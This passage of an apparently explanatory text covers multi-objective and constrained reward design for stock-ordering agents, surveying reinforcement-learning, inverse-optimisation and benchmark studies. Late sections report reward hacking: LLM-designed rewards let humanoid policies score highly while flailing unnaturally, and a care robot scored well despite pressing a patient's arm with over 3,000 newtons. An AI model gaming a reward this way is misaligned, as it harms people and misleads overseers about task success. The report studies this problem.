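|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4 | 368 | 476 |
| Pickup delay first | 0 | 2,034 | 853 |

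Removing the last four minutes of pickup delay added 1,666 minutes of delivery delay, or nearly four minutes per order. The solver does not guarantee the best plan, so a better one with no pickup delay may exist. In another city, putting delivery delay first had a much smaller effect, cutting that delay from 166 minutes to 144 and raising travel to pickups from 340 minutes to 381.

Priorities work best when the top goal has a level that counts as good enough. If the owner prioritises reducing shortage only until it falls to 70, both B and C qualify, and the agent picks B because it costs less to hold. This amounts to a limit on shortage, plus an instruction to get as close as possible when the limit can't be met.

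### Minimising the worst shortfall

A Chebyshev objective scores each plan by its worst result. The designer picks a reference level for each goal, measures how far the plan falls short of each level, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and keeps only the largest:

score = max[w₁ × (holding − reference), w₂ × (shortage − reference)].

If the reference levels are the lowest cost available on each goal, which is 10 for both, and both weights are 1, then A is 90 above its reference level on shortage and C is 90 above on holding. B is 50 above on both, so it wins because its largest gap is the smallest. If the two weights must add up to 1, B wins whenever the weight on holding is between about 0.36 and 0.64, so the owner does not need to choose an exact value.

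An ordinary solver can minimise the largest weighted shortfall by minimising an extra variable t, while requiring every weighted shortfall to be at most t. De Weer and colleagues studied an equivalent form, which can reach every efficient plan even when the region is not convex. It always has a solution, because t can grow until some plan fits. In their experiments, it worked better than weighted sums or limits when there were gaps and inward bends.

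Because only the worst shortfall counts, the agent can ignore improvements on other goals. *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) notes that the method sometimes returns plans that are not efficient. For example, a contract with costs of 60 and 40 would tie with B at a shortfall of 50, although it is better on shortage and no worse on holding. Adding a hundredth of the summed shortfalls to each score breaks the tie correctly, giving the new contract 50.8 and B 51.

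That repair does not help with D, whose worst shortfall is 51. The agent still prefers B, giving up a saving of 40 on shortage to save 1 on holding. The choice also depends on the reference levels. An owner who aims for a holding cost of 50 and no shortages will get C, because B falls short by 60 on shortage and C by only 50 on holding.

### Diminishing returns on each goal

The designer can also make each additional dollar of a cost count more than the last. For example, squaring the costs before adding them gives A and C a score of 10,100 each and B a score of 7,200, so B wins because its score is lowest. B also wins with any other power above about 1.25. Economists would call this diminishing returns, since cutting a cost from 100 to 90 is worth more than cutting it from 20 to 10.

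The agent always picks an efficient plan if the score gets worse whenever any cost rises. It also keeps trading one cost against another at a sensible rate where the other rules stop. When plan D is available, the squares add up to 4,121 and the agent picks D.

The curve is hard to justify, though. An owner may be able to say what a customer's wait is worth, but few people can say whether the right power is 1.5 or 3. As the power rises, the largest cost increasingly dominates the total, and the rule approaches the Chebyshev objective. If the power is too low, the rule may also miss an efficient plan that sits in a deep inward bend.

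When a plan runs over time, the designer must also decide whether to apply the curve before or after averaging. Suppose the shop alternated weekly between A and C. Squaring and adding each week's costs, then averaging across weeks, gives 10,100, which is worse than B. Averaging the costs first gives 55 and 55, and squaring and adding those gives 6,050, which is better than B. Customers who suffer in the bad weeks would probably prefer the first calculation, while an accountant interested in the year's totals might prefer the second.

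### Training a policy under a limit

An optimiser can check a limit against each plan before choosing. A reinforcement-learning agent discovers what its policy costs only by running it, so it needs a way to learn the limit. Constrained reinforcement learning usually states the problem as

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) is the average total reward of policy π over an episode (one complete run), C(π) is its average total of whatever the limit covers, and d is the limit. Many methods then combine the two in a formula called the Lagrangian:

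L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d).

The number λ, called the multiplier, is a weight that the program sets for itself. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and measure the average cost.
2. Adjust the policy to raise its reward minus λ times its cost.
3. Raise λ if the average cost was above the limit, and lower it if the cost was below, but never take it below zero.
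4. Go back to the first step until the policy and λ settle.

In the weekly shop, suppose the limit is an average of 1.4 units short per week. The multiplier then takes the place of the shortage penalty. If it starts at $4 and rises by $1 for each unit of excess shortage, and the agent finds the best target in every round, training begins like this:

| Round | Multiplier | Stock target | Average units short |
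|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | 125 | 3.3 |
| 2 | $5.93 | 132 | 2.2 |
| 3 | $6.73 | 134 | 1.9 |
| 4 | $7.25 | 135 | 1.8 |
| Eventually | $9.00 | 138 | 1.4 |

The multiplier settles at the limit's shadow price, which is the rate at which the main objective would improve if the owner loosened the limit slightly. In practice, the policy improves only a little in each round, and the program estimates the quantity being limited from a few noisy episodes. The multiplier can therefore overshoot, and the policy may swing between breaking the limit and being far too cautious.

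### Why an average limit can fail in single episodes

The limit applies to an average over episodes, so a policy can satisfy it even if most episodes exceed it. In the three-contract example, with a shortage limit of 70 and a new choice every year, the agent still never picks B, because the Lagrangian is a weighted sum for any fixed λ. The agent picks A while λ is below 1, and λ rises because A's shortage cost is 30 over the limit. Once λ passes 1, the agent switches to C, which is 60 under the limit, and λ falls again.

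If the agent keeps switching this way, it chooses A in two years out of three. The shortage cost then averages exactly 70 and the holding cost averages 40, which is cheaper than B. But the shortage cost is 100 in two years out of three. This is a good result if the limit protects a yearly budget that can carry over. If a customer leaves after one bad year, the shop needs B, and the limit has to apply to each year separately.

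Chance can have this effect without any switching. The weekly shop runs out in 10% of weeks and is about 14 units short in those weeks, which averages to 1.4 units across all weeks.

A designer who cares about bad episodes can measure them directly. Kotecha and del Rio Chanona (2025) did this in *MORSE* using conditional value at risk, the average result in a chosen share of the worst cases. They trained policies for a simulated supply chain on this measure, estimated from 500 episodes per policy. They then randomly picked one of these policies and one trained on ordinary averages, and ran each 1,000 times. The risk-trained policy had better worst cases on profit, emissions and delivery time, although a comparison of two policies is weak evidence of how large the benefit is in general.

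Some limits can be enforced without learning. A few lines of code can cut any order that would overfill the stockroom, whatever the policy proposes. This works because the shop controls its orders, but it can't work for shortages, which also depend on how many customers turn up.

### How well current methods keep to limits

In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) built nine simulated planning problems, including inventory, power generation, maintenance and chemical production, to test constrained reinforcement learning. They ran eight existing algorithms and allowed each an average violation score of up to 25 per episode. Nearly all the problems were deterministic, so a conventional solver could calculate the best possible reward for comparison.

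The most reliable algorithm, TRPOLag, stayed within the violation budget in only five of the eight settings in the main comparison. It combines a Lagrange multiplier with a cap on how far the policy can change in one update. CPO, which builds the limit into each update, did so in four settings, and the other six algorithms did so in one to three settings each.

The inventory problem was among the easier ones. It covered 30 days and had one market, one retailer, two distributors, three producers and two suppliers of raw materials. At least one algorithm stayed within the budget and came within 35% of the best reward, though that is a generous standard. TRPOLag was Pareto-efficient in the other seven settings, but on inventory OnCRPO matched or beat it on both reward and violations. OnCRPO has no multiplier. It improves the reward while the policy is within its limits and reduces violations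 when it is not.

No algorithm performed acceptably on blending liquids or on two kinds of factory scheduling. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this to yes-or-no decisions and to constraints that link one period to the next. A small change in an action can start a different task or use up a resource that a later task needs, so the violation score jumps, the multiplier becomes noisy, and training oscillates. These are often the same problems in which weighted sums miss efficient plans.

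Training results also did not reliably predict evaluation results. On the inventory problem, one algorithm's violations and another's reward each differed by more than 30% between the end of training and the evaluation. A buyer should therefore ask for violation figures from the finished policy. For a problem small enough to solve directly, a conventional solver that enforces the limits exactly is still the safer choice.

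### Learning a set of policies and choosing later

All the rules so far require someone to decide on weights, limits or priorities before the agent starts. Multi-objective reinforcement learning postpones that decision. It gives the agent a separate reward for each goal, trains many policies and keeps only the efficient ones. People then choose from those.

Researchers often score such a set by its hypervolume, the size of the region of results that at least one plan in the set matches or beats, bounded by a fixed bad result. With (110, 110) as the bad result, contracts A and C have a hypervolume of 1,900. Adding B raises it to 3,500, even though no choice of weights would make B the best contract.

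Rachman and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of producing a set of trade-off solutions for a supply-chain problem with goals for profit, emissions and equal service. For the weighted-sum baseline, they trained PPO, a standard single-goal algorithm, separately on each of 21 weight combinations with ten random starts each, for a total of 210 runs per network. MORL/D, the multi-objective method, trains several policies together, and some versions shift the weights towards parts of the trade-off curve that the set does not yet cover. NSGA-II, an evolutionary method, searches directly for a full schedule of production and deliveries.

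| Method | Hypervolume | Plans in a set | Minutes to produce a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum PPO | Highest on all three networks | 21 | 210–378 |
| MORL/D | Middle | 30–70 | 84–111 |
| NSGA-II | Lowest | 50–130 | 10–47 |

The weighted-sum baseline scored highest on hypervolume, the main measure of quality. Rachman and colleagues still prefer MORL/D because its plans were about eleven times as dense on the most complex network, which would give a manager fewer gaps between options. They also suspect that large profits inflated the baseline's hypervolume. These results give a firm little reason to abandon the weighted sum if it needs one good policy and roughly knows its weights.

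The study also does not show whether weighted sums missed any plans like B, because MORL/D used them internally too. The baseline's policies produced little and lost the most demand on the two simpler networks. The objective had no direct penalty for unmet demand, so cutting production was an easy way to cut emissions.

Retraining the whole set whenever the network changes takes a lot of computation. In *MIRACL*, Rachman and colleagues first trained one general policy on many random supply chains, then adapted it to each new one. Adaptation took 5,000 to 20,000 simulated steps, compared with about 500,000 for training from scratch. Hypervolume was about 10% higher than the baselines' on the simple network and 6% higher on the moderate one. On the complex network it was about 20% lower than MORL/D's, but with ten runs each the difference was not statistically significant.

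A ready-made set of policies is most useful when priorities change suddenly. Kotecha and del Rio Chanona evolved a population of ordering policies for profit, emissions and delivery time, then introduced a tax on high emissions at step 200 of a simulation. The operator could switch at once to a cleaner policy from the set. In a three-site network, switching protected profit and reduced emissions, but deliveries took longer. The researchers reported better results on all three goals than two other multi-objective algorithms, but they did not test their method against a weighted sum.

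Choosing later still involves a trade-off, but it lets people compare real plans, as they can on an exchange curve. In one of Ceyhan's tests on courier data, one plan had 144 minutes of delivery delay and 381 minutes of travel to pickups, while another had 158 and 350. A manager can judge whether 14 more minutes of delay, spread over 349 orders, is worth 31 fewer minutes of travel. Comparing plans gets much harder with three or more goals and dozens of plans, and someone may have to narrow the set with limits first.

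### Whether one reward is enough

Researchers also disagree about whether a single number can express everything an agent should aim for. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argued in *Reward Is Enough* that maximising a reward could account for all the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social behaviour. They held that a scalar reward, which is one number at each step, could represent weighted combinations of goals and different attitudes to risk.

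Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*. They accept that agents can learn by maximising reward, but argue that one number is not enough to explain intelligence in animals and machines or to build general AI that respects human values. An agent with separate rewards can adapt when people's priorities change. Maximising one fixed total may lead an agent to sacrifice something important, a risk that Vamplew and colleagues consider unacceptable in a very capable system.

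Part of this dispute comes from confusing a single score with a weighted sum. In a one-off choice among A, B and C, the sum of squares gives each option a single score, and B's is the best. The difficulty arises in reinforcement learning because the agent adds up rewards over time, and each reward normally depends only on the current state and action.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are some tasks that no reward of this kind can express. Suppose, for example, that a shop orders from supplier X or supplier Y on weekdays and again at weekends, and wants to use the same supplier throughout, without caring which. If always using X and always using Y are both optimal, then X must be a best choice on weekdays and Y a best choice at weekends. Using X on weekdays and Y at weekends is therefore also optimal, even though the shop wanted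 to avoid mixing suppliers.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that a scalar Markovian reward cannot express most rules for combining several goals, and that the rules it can express amount to weighted sums. Such a reward therefore generally cannot express limits on averages, strict priorities or Chebyshev scores of long-run totals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies the conditions on a person's preferences under which a scalar reward is enough. One is continuity, which rules out treating one goal as infinitely more important than another.

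These results support Vamplew and colleagues on what a simple reward can express, but designers can often avoid the restriction by giving the agent a memory. If the state records which supplier the shop used last, a penalty for switching solves the supplier problem. If the state records the year's holding and shortage costs so far, the agent can receive one reward at the end of the year, calculated from the totals by any formula. The added memory makes the learning problem larger, and a year-end reward arrives long after most of the orders that earned it.

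## Getting weights from people's choices, trial runs and language models

The methods so far need someone to state a weight, a limit or a target. Many firms instead have years of orders from a planner who never wrote a weight down, and those orders contain information about the planner's trade-off. Suppose the weekly shop's planner has always brought stock up to 149 units, which covers demand in about 95% of weeks. With a holding cost of $1, that target is best only if the shortage penalty is about $19, so the planner acts as if each customer's wait costs $19.

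### Working backwards from past orders

This calculation is a simple case of inverse optimisation, which works backwards from decisions to an objective that would make them optimal or nearly so. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) distinguishes two versions. The classical version requires every recorded decision to be exactly optimal, and if several objectives meet that requirement, it usually selects the one closest to an earlier guess. The data-driven version allows an imperfect fit and minimises the error.

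A record of choices usually fits a range of ratios between the weights. If the planner can only choose targets in multiples of 10, a target of 150 is the best choice at any shortage penalty from about $14 to $28. The classical method would then give a penalty of $14 if the earlier guess was $9, and $28 if it was $40.

*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves that when a problem with linear costs and constraints has a best plan, that plan almost always fits a whole range of objectives. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 removes differences of scale, but it leaves a single answer only under particular conditions. With the three supply contracts, for example, an owner who signs contract A reveals only that holding cost carries at least half of the total weight.

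Records of real decisions rarely fit any objective exactly. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026), an industrial case study, infers planners' weights by finding those under which their plans fall least short of the optimum. It allows for a shortfall because uncertainty and rules of thumb often lead planners away from the optimum.

Weights inferred from the owner's choices can lead the agent to choose something the owner did not want. Suppose the owner signs contract B rather than A or C, but no weighted sum of the two goals ranks B first. B comes closest to ranking first when both weights are one half, but an agent with those weights will choose A or C.

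Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, calls weights fitted this way compromise weights. The paper's method looks for weights whose best plan beats the recorded decision on every measure, rather than weights that reproduce it. This can't help with contract B, since neither A nor C beats it on both counts. But suppose the owner had signed a contract costing 70 and 65 when contract D, at 61 and 20, was also available. Any weight from about 0.2 to 0.6 on holding would lead the agent to choose D. In tests on artificial and real data, the method predicted such improvements better than existing methods did.

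### Habit, error and biased forecasts

The $19 estimate assumes that the planner forecasts correctly and orders deliberately. If either assumption is wrong, the same orders can imply a lower penalty. If the planner wrongly believes that demand averages 110 units, a target of 149 is 1.3 standard deviations above the expected level, and the implied penalty falls to about $9.30. If the planner set that target years ago, when the standard deviation was 40, and has kept it out of habit, the implied penalty at the time was about $8.

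Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008), in *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, studied the records of 258 heart operations for which hospital staff had to reserve operating-room time. Reserving too much leaves the room idle and reserving too little makes the schedule overrun, so the choice has the same structure as setting a stock target. The researchers estimated the likely spread of durations for each operation from the procedure, the patient and the surgeon. They then calculated the chance that the operation would finish within its reserved time, and converted that chance into a ratio between the costs of idle time and overruns.

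The bookings implied that the hospital treated an idle minute as about 60% more costly than a minute of overrun. Earlier research on hospital costs had found the opposite, with overruns costing 75% more than idle time. Poor forecasts may explain the difference. Operations that combined several procedures overran 75% of the time, against about 60% for the others, which suggests overconfidence about difficult cases. Surgeons may also have understated durations to fit their cases into the schedule. When the researchers assumed, based on earlier studies, that forecasts were 20% too short, the implied cost of an idle minute fell to about half that of a minute of overrun.

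Olivares and colleagues could not separate bias from preference using the bookings alone, but they note that this is possible if some cases are more uncertain than others. Suppose the shop's planner also orders a product whose demand has a standard deviation of 60. The planner would keep about 99 units above average demand if the forecasts were correct and the penalty were $19, but about 88 if the forecasts were 10 units too high and the penalty were $9.30. Recording the planner's forecast next to each order is easier, where the firm can manage it.

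### Asking people to compare plans

Past orders cover only the trade-offs that someone happened to face. A firm can also show people pairs of plans and ask which they prefer, which demands less of them than the points that swing weights require. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual model for such answers in 1952. If plans X and Y have weekly costs C(X) and C(Y), the chance that a person picks Y is

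P(Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[C(X) − C(Y)] / s)).

Here s is a dollar amount that measures how inconsistent the person's answers are. The person has a 50% chance of choosing Y when the plans cost the same and a 73% chance when Y is cheaper by s.

Let X be the shop's target of 138, with 40 units left over and 1.4 short, and let Y be the target of 149, with 50 left over and 0.6 short. The current estimate of the shortage penalty p is $9, and s is $5. X then costs $52.60 and Y costs $55.40, so the model gives a 36% chance that the owner will pick Y. If the owner does pick Y, the program raises its estimate:

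new p = old p + step × [1 − P(Y)] × (1.4 − 0.6) / s.

The designer chooses the step, which controls how far one answer can move the estimate. With a step of 10, p rises to $10.02, and the model's chance of Y rises to 40%. If the owner had picked X, the term in square brackets would have been −P(Y), and p would have fallen to $8.42. Unexpected answers therefore move the estimate further than expected ones.

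Repeating this one question would not determine p. If the owner picks Y 60% of the time, the penalty p could be $15 with s at $5, or $23 with s at $20. To find both p and s, the comparisons must include at least two different rates of exchange between stock and shortages. In the first pair, 10 more units of stock reduce the shortage by 0.8 units, while in a second pair, with targets of 149 and 170, 20 more units reduce it by 0.5.

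With more goals, each pair of plans gives a list of differences, one for each measure. The comparisons identify the weights only if they include as many independent lists as there are measures. Every measure must therefore differ in some pairs, and no group of measures may always change in the same proportions. If each extra delivery always comes with two more units of waste, the answers show how much weight people give the combination, but not how much they give deliveries or waste separately.

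The answers must also fall on both sides of the trade-off. An owner who picks the fuller shelf every time shows only that p is high, and repeated updates would keep raising it without limit. The answers are also only as reliable as people's judgement. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gives this warning about the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which checks an existing reward against people's preferences.

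### Treating stated weights as evidence

Even a designer who writes the weights down has usually thought about only a few situations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, let the agent take this into account. Their agent treats the stated weights as evidence of what the designer wants, gathered in the situations the designer had in mind. It assumes that a designer is more likely to state weights that lead to good behaviour there:

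P(stated weights | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ).

The list φ gives the average of each measure when an agent follows the stated weights in those situations. The product w·φ is the value of that behaviour under the true weights, and β is larger for a more competent designer. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate for the true weights. A candidate becomes more likely if this behaviour scores well under it compared with the behaviour other stated weights would have produced. An exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every objective the designer could have written, so the researchers used approximations.

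The agent then draws a sample of candidate weights and chooses the plan that does best under the least favourable of them. In familiar situations the candidates mostly rank plans similarly and the agent loses little by being cautious, but in a new situation the rankings may differ sharply.

Suppose the shop's manager set the $9 penalty and $1 holding cost with shampoo in mind, and the agent now has to order yoghurt that spoils after a week. No shampoo ever spoiled, so any spoilage charge would have led to the same shampoo orders. If the possible charges range from nothing to $5 a unit, the cautious agent plans for $5. Each leftover pot then costs $6, and the agent orders up to 108 pots. An agent that took the original weights literally would order up to 138.

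The researchers tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer wanted a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and tested it on a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then faced a new map that was 5% lava, which the designer had never considered. A robot that took its reward literally often drove through the lava, while the cautious robot mostly avoided it. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed began to conflict, because the robot went to a target on which both still agreed.

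In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square instead of a terrain label. The cautious robot still did well when the designer's reward used those measurements directly. All the robots did much worse when a program first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for a target.

The drawback of such caution is that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. The robot also needs a reference point, since a reward is only good or bad compared with something. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each plan with average behaviour in the original situations. A robot can often stay safe by keeping to familiar ground, but a stock-ordering agent doesn't have that option. If it doesn't know how harmful a shortage of a new medicine would be, ordering only a little would be reckless.

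Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan's *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets people write a separate reward for each situation, then combines these into a set of probable true rewards. He and Dragan's *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for test situations that would reveal the most about the designer's intentions. In trials starting from six random sets of situations, it recovered better rewards than choosing tests at random or choosing the ones that looked hardest. In one useful test, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. These trials used a simulated designer, so they do not show how well real people would respond to the tests.

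### Experts who tune rewards by trial and error

Most designers still adjust the weights, train the agent, watch what it does and then adjust the weights again. Knox and colleagues heard from the teams behind eight publications on self-driving cars, and all eight had tuned their rewards this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 22 of the 24 specialists they surveyed did the same, then studied how well the method works.

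Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should avoid being hungry for as many of them as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

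Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted an invalid reward, meaning that for at least some positions of the food and water, the policy that scored best under that reward did worse on the real task than the best possible policy. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite corners.

The most common cause was ranking the four states from worst to best and assigning matching numbers. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay by the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at every step, because going to the food risks becoming thirsty far from the water. The ranking is sensible, but an agent adds up rewards over time, which only 30% of participants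 mentioned.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward suits one algorithm but not others. They examined the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in at least the easier layouts. For 15 of them (68%), a discarded reward did much better than the final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's discarded reward scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms, while the final choice scored about 1,000.

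In a larger computer experiment with a similar result, researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did the real task, then repeated this with a different discount factor. The rankings barely correlated (0.04 to 0.12). Weights that worked well in a trial can therefore fail after a change that seems purely technical.

The study used only one toy problem, and an hour is a short time. But the task was so simple that any of the available algorithms could have learned it from the goal of avoiding hunger alone, and 97% of participants still added other rewards. Booth and colleagues advise writing one reward to define the task and another as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. In the shop example, the $9 penalty belongs to the first reward. An engineer may train the agent on a different reward, but should judge the result using the $9 penalty.

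### Reward functions from language models

Language models can now do this tuning. The model reads a description of the task, often along with the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each, the system keeps the reward function whose policy did best, and the model revises it. In one round with a simulated robot that had to press a button, eight such functions led to success rates from 0% to 89%.

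*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that represents 14 of these methods in one program. The researchers compared six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and breeds new ones from them, came first in three of the four sets of tasks. The other five methods did about equally well.

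They also tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- judging rewards by success at the task
- showing the model its last four turns.

Later rounds of revision added less and less. The researchers suggest this is probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and the model mainly adjusts the coefficients instead of changing what the rewards measure. A separate check on ten robot-arm tasks is consistent with this. They measured how far each method's best reward was from the one supplied with the simulator. The policies improved, but over five rounds the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten.

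A language model can therefore search for weights that train an ordering agent's policy well, but the definition of "well" still has to come from outside the search. For example, if the search scores each policy by holding cost plus $9 for every unit short, someone has to choose the $9 first. BIRD covers only robot control, so it is unclear how well these methods would work for managing stock.

Some strange behaviour also scored highly. In tasks that asked a humanoid robot to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75% of the success threshold, but raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. The researchers then wrote two simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well, so the fault lay in the benchmark's reward. In a care task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's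 arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

These judgements of naturalness come from two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper, who watched 257 video clips between them. They agreed fairly well on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83), but less well on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). The humanoid result is more reliable than these figures suggest, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

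Some methods replace human raters with a language model given images of the robot. On poor policies, Opus 5's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as those of the two human raters. On the best policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly double the human raters' 0.23. The model was therefore least reliable at telling a good policy from a very good one, which matters most in the later rounds of a search.

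## How far ahead and how widely the agent should look

Even with correct weights, an agent places bad orders if its objective covers too short a period or leaves out part of the supply chain. Neither problem has come up in the weekly shop example so far, but few real shops are that simple, so a designer needs to know when it is safe to look only one week ahead.

### When one week is enough

*Optimality of Myopic Inventory Policies for Several Substitute Products* (Ignall and Veinott, 1969) defines a myopic ordering policy as one that minimises expected cost in the current period alone. Such a policy can still be the best over many periods. Veinott's earlier paper, *Optimal Policy for a Multi-Product, Dynamic, Nonstationary Inventory Problem* (1965), gives conditions that make the best stock targets easy to calculate, even when demand and costs change from period to period.

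The main condition, as *Inventory Control with Modulated Demand and a Partially Observed Modulation Process* (2018) restates it, is that when the agent orders up to this period's target, the leftover stock never exceeds the next period's target, however low demand turns out to be. The weekly shop meets this condition because its target is 138 units every week, so it can never have more than that left on Monday.

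The condition can fail when demand is falling. *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two periods in which each sale earns $1 and each leftover unit costs $1 per period. Demand in the first period is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and nobody wants the product in the second. An agent that counts only the first period stocks 50 units, for an average profit of $12.50 over the two periods. Stocking 33 units would raise the average to $16.67, because fewer unsold units would be left to store in the second period.

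A fall in demand is harmless if leftover stock can't exceed the new target. In another of their calculations, the target drops from 17 units to 11, but the one-period rule remains optimal because first-period demand is always high enough to bring stock down to the new target. They also prove that the one-period target can be too high but never too low, provided that orders arrive immediately, have no size limit and cost nothing to place. The more familiar problem, in which an agent runs out of stock because it did not look ahead, arises when one of these conditions fails.

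### Peaks, delays and spoilage

A known peak in demand does not by itself require the agent to plan ahead. If the weekly shop expects demand of 160 units in one week instead of 100, the agent can raise its target to 198 that Monday and return it to 138 the next. More than 138 units would be left over only if demand in the peak week fell below 60, which has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of happening.

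Delivery delays matter much more. If goods take three weeks to arrive, an agent that counts only this week's costs will order nothing, because no order it places can change those costs. Veinott's model allows for a fixed delay as long as every customer waits when stock runs out. The designer then scores each order on the costs of the week it arrives, and the agent compares its target with the stock on the shelf and on its way, minus the units customers are waiting for. The shop's target has to cover four weeks of demand, so it is 477 units.

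The problem is much harder if customers leave when the shelf is empty. Liu and colleagues note that no simple optimal policy is known for this case, because the best order depends on when each earlier order will arrive. Their rule simulates demand up to the week the new order is due. It then applies roughly the same test as the weekly shop, adding a unit as long as the likely saving from a sale exceeds the likely cost of holding it.

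The simulation subtracts only units that the shop would sell. A textbook target also subtracts demand that the shop loses while its shelf is empty, so it overstates the shortage the new order must fill. The full system scored 0.631 on the test problems in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, compared with 0.538 for the best earlier method. For artificial demand with a four-week delay, it scored 0.67 against 0.56. The system also forecasts demand differently, so the delay rule may account for only part of the improvement.

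Spoilage violates another assumption of myopic policies. According to *The Finite Horizon Nonstationary Stochastic Inventory Problem*, they value each leftover unit at its full purchase price. That is reasonable for shampoo, which the shop can sell next week instead of buying more, but not for expired yoghurt. If a product lasts exactly one week, the designer can add the purchase price to the cost of a leftover unit, and the agent can again plan one week at a time. If it lasts three weeks, the agent also has to track the age of the stock, because 40 fresh pots and 40 pots that expire tomorrow require different orders.

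### A peak that exceeds capacity

Now suppose the shop can receive at most 120 units a week. Demand is 100 units every week except week 4, when it is 160. The agent knows this in advance, and goods again arrive on the day it orders them. Each leftover unit still costs $1 a week, and each unit short still costs $9.

The table shows what three agents do. Their horizons are one, two and three weeks, counting the current week. A negative balance means that customers are waiting.

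| Week | Demand | Order (1 week) | Closing balance (1 week) | Order (2 weeks) | Closing balance (2 weeks) | Order (3 weeks) | Closing balance (3 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 20 | 120 | 40 |
| 4 | 160 | 120 | −40 | 120 | −20 | 120 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 120 | −20 | 120 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
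| 6 | 100 | 120 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total cost | | | $540 | | $200 | | $60 |

The agent with a one-week horizon orders 100 units in each of the first three weeks, since anything more would add a holding cost with no benefit that week. In week 4 it can get only 120 units, so 40 customers wait, at a cost of $360. The spare capacity in week 5 serves only 20 of them, and the other 20 cost a further $180.

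With a two-week horizon, the agent does not see the week 4 peak until week 3. It uses that week's spare capacity to order 20 extra units, which cost $20 to hold, but the shop is still 20 units short in week 4, at a cost of $180. With a three-week horizon, the agent starts ordering extra units in week 2 and has 40 ready by week 4. It pays $20 in holding costs in week 2 and $40 in week 3, and no customer waits.

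Adding a fourth week to the horizon would make no difference, because the peak exceeds capacity by 40 units and an ordinary week has 20 units to spare, so the agent only needs to start two weeks early. For a peak of 220 units, it would need to start five weeks early. A designer can find a suitable horizon by lengthening it until this week's order stops changing, and should repeat the test in the weeks before known peaks.

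The agent does not have to repeat the whole calculation every week if the same peaks recur. *Stochastic Inventory Models with Limited Production Capacity and Periodically Varying Parameters* covers cases where demand, costs and capacity follow a repeating cycle and customers wait when stock runs out. The best policy then sets a stock target for each period in the cycle, and the agent orders up to that target or as close as capacity allows. The calculation of these targets must still include later costs.

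### Discounting as a soft horizon

Reinforcement-learning agents usually have a discount factor, γ, instead of a fixed cut-off, so costs fade with distance but never quite disappear.

The capacity example shows how this can change an order. Building a unit in week 2 for the peak in week 4 costs $1 that week and $1 the next, and saves $9 in week 4. Valued from week 2, it pays only if

9γ² > 1 + γ,

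which requires γ to be above about 0.39 a week.

A designer can set such a low weekly factor by accident when the agent's steps are shorter than a week. A daily factor of 0.87, for example, shrinks to 0.38 over seven days. If costs fall due weekly, the agent will skip the extra order in week 2 but still build in week 3, because 9γ is then well above 1, and the shop will pay $200 instead of $60. This is the same mistake the agent that looked two weeks ahead made, even though this agent has an unlimited horizon.

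| Daily discount factor | Weight of a cost one week away | Weight of a cost 13 weeks away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 38% | Almost zero |
| 0.95 | 70% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 93% | 40% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% |

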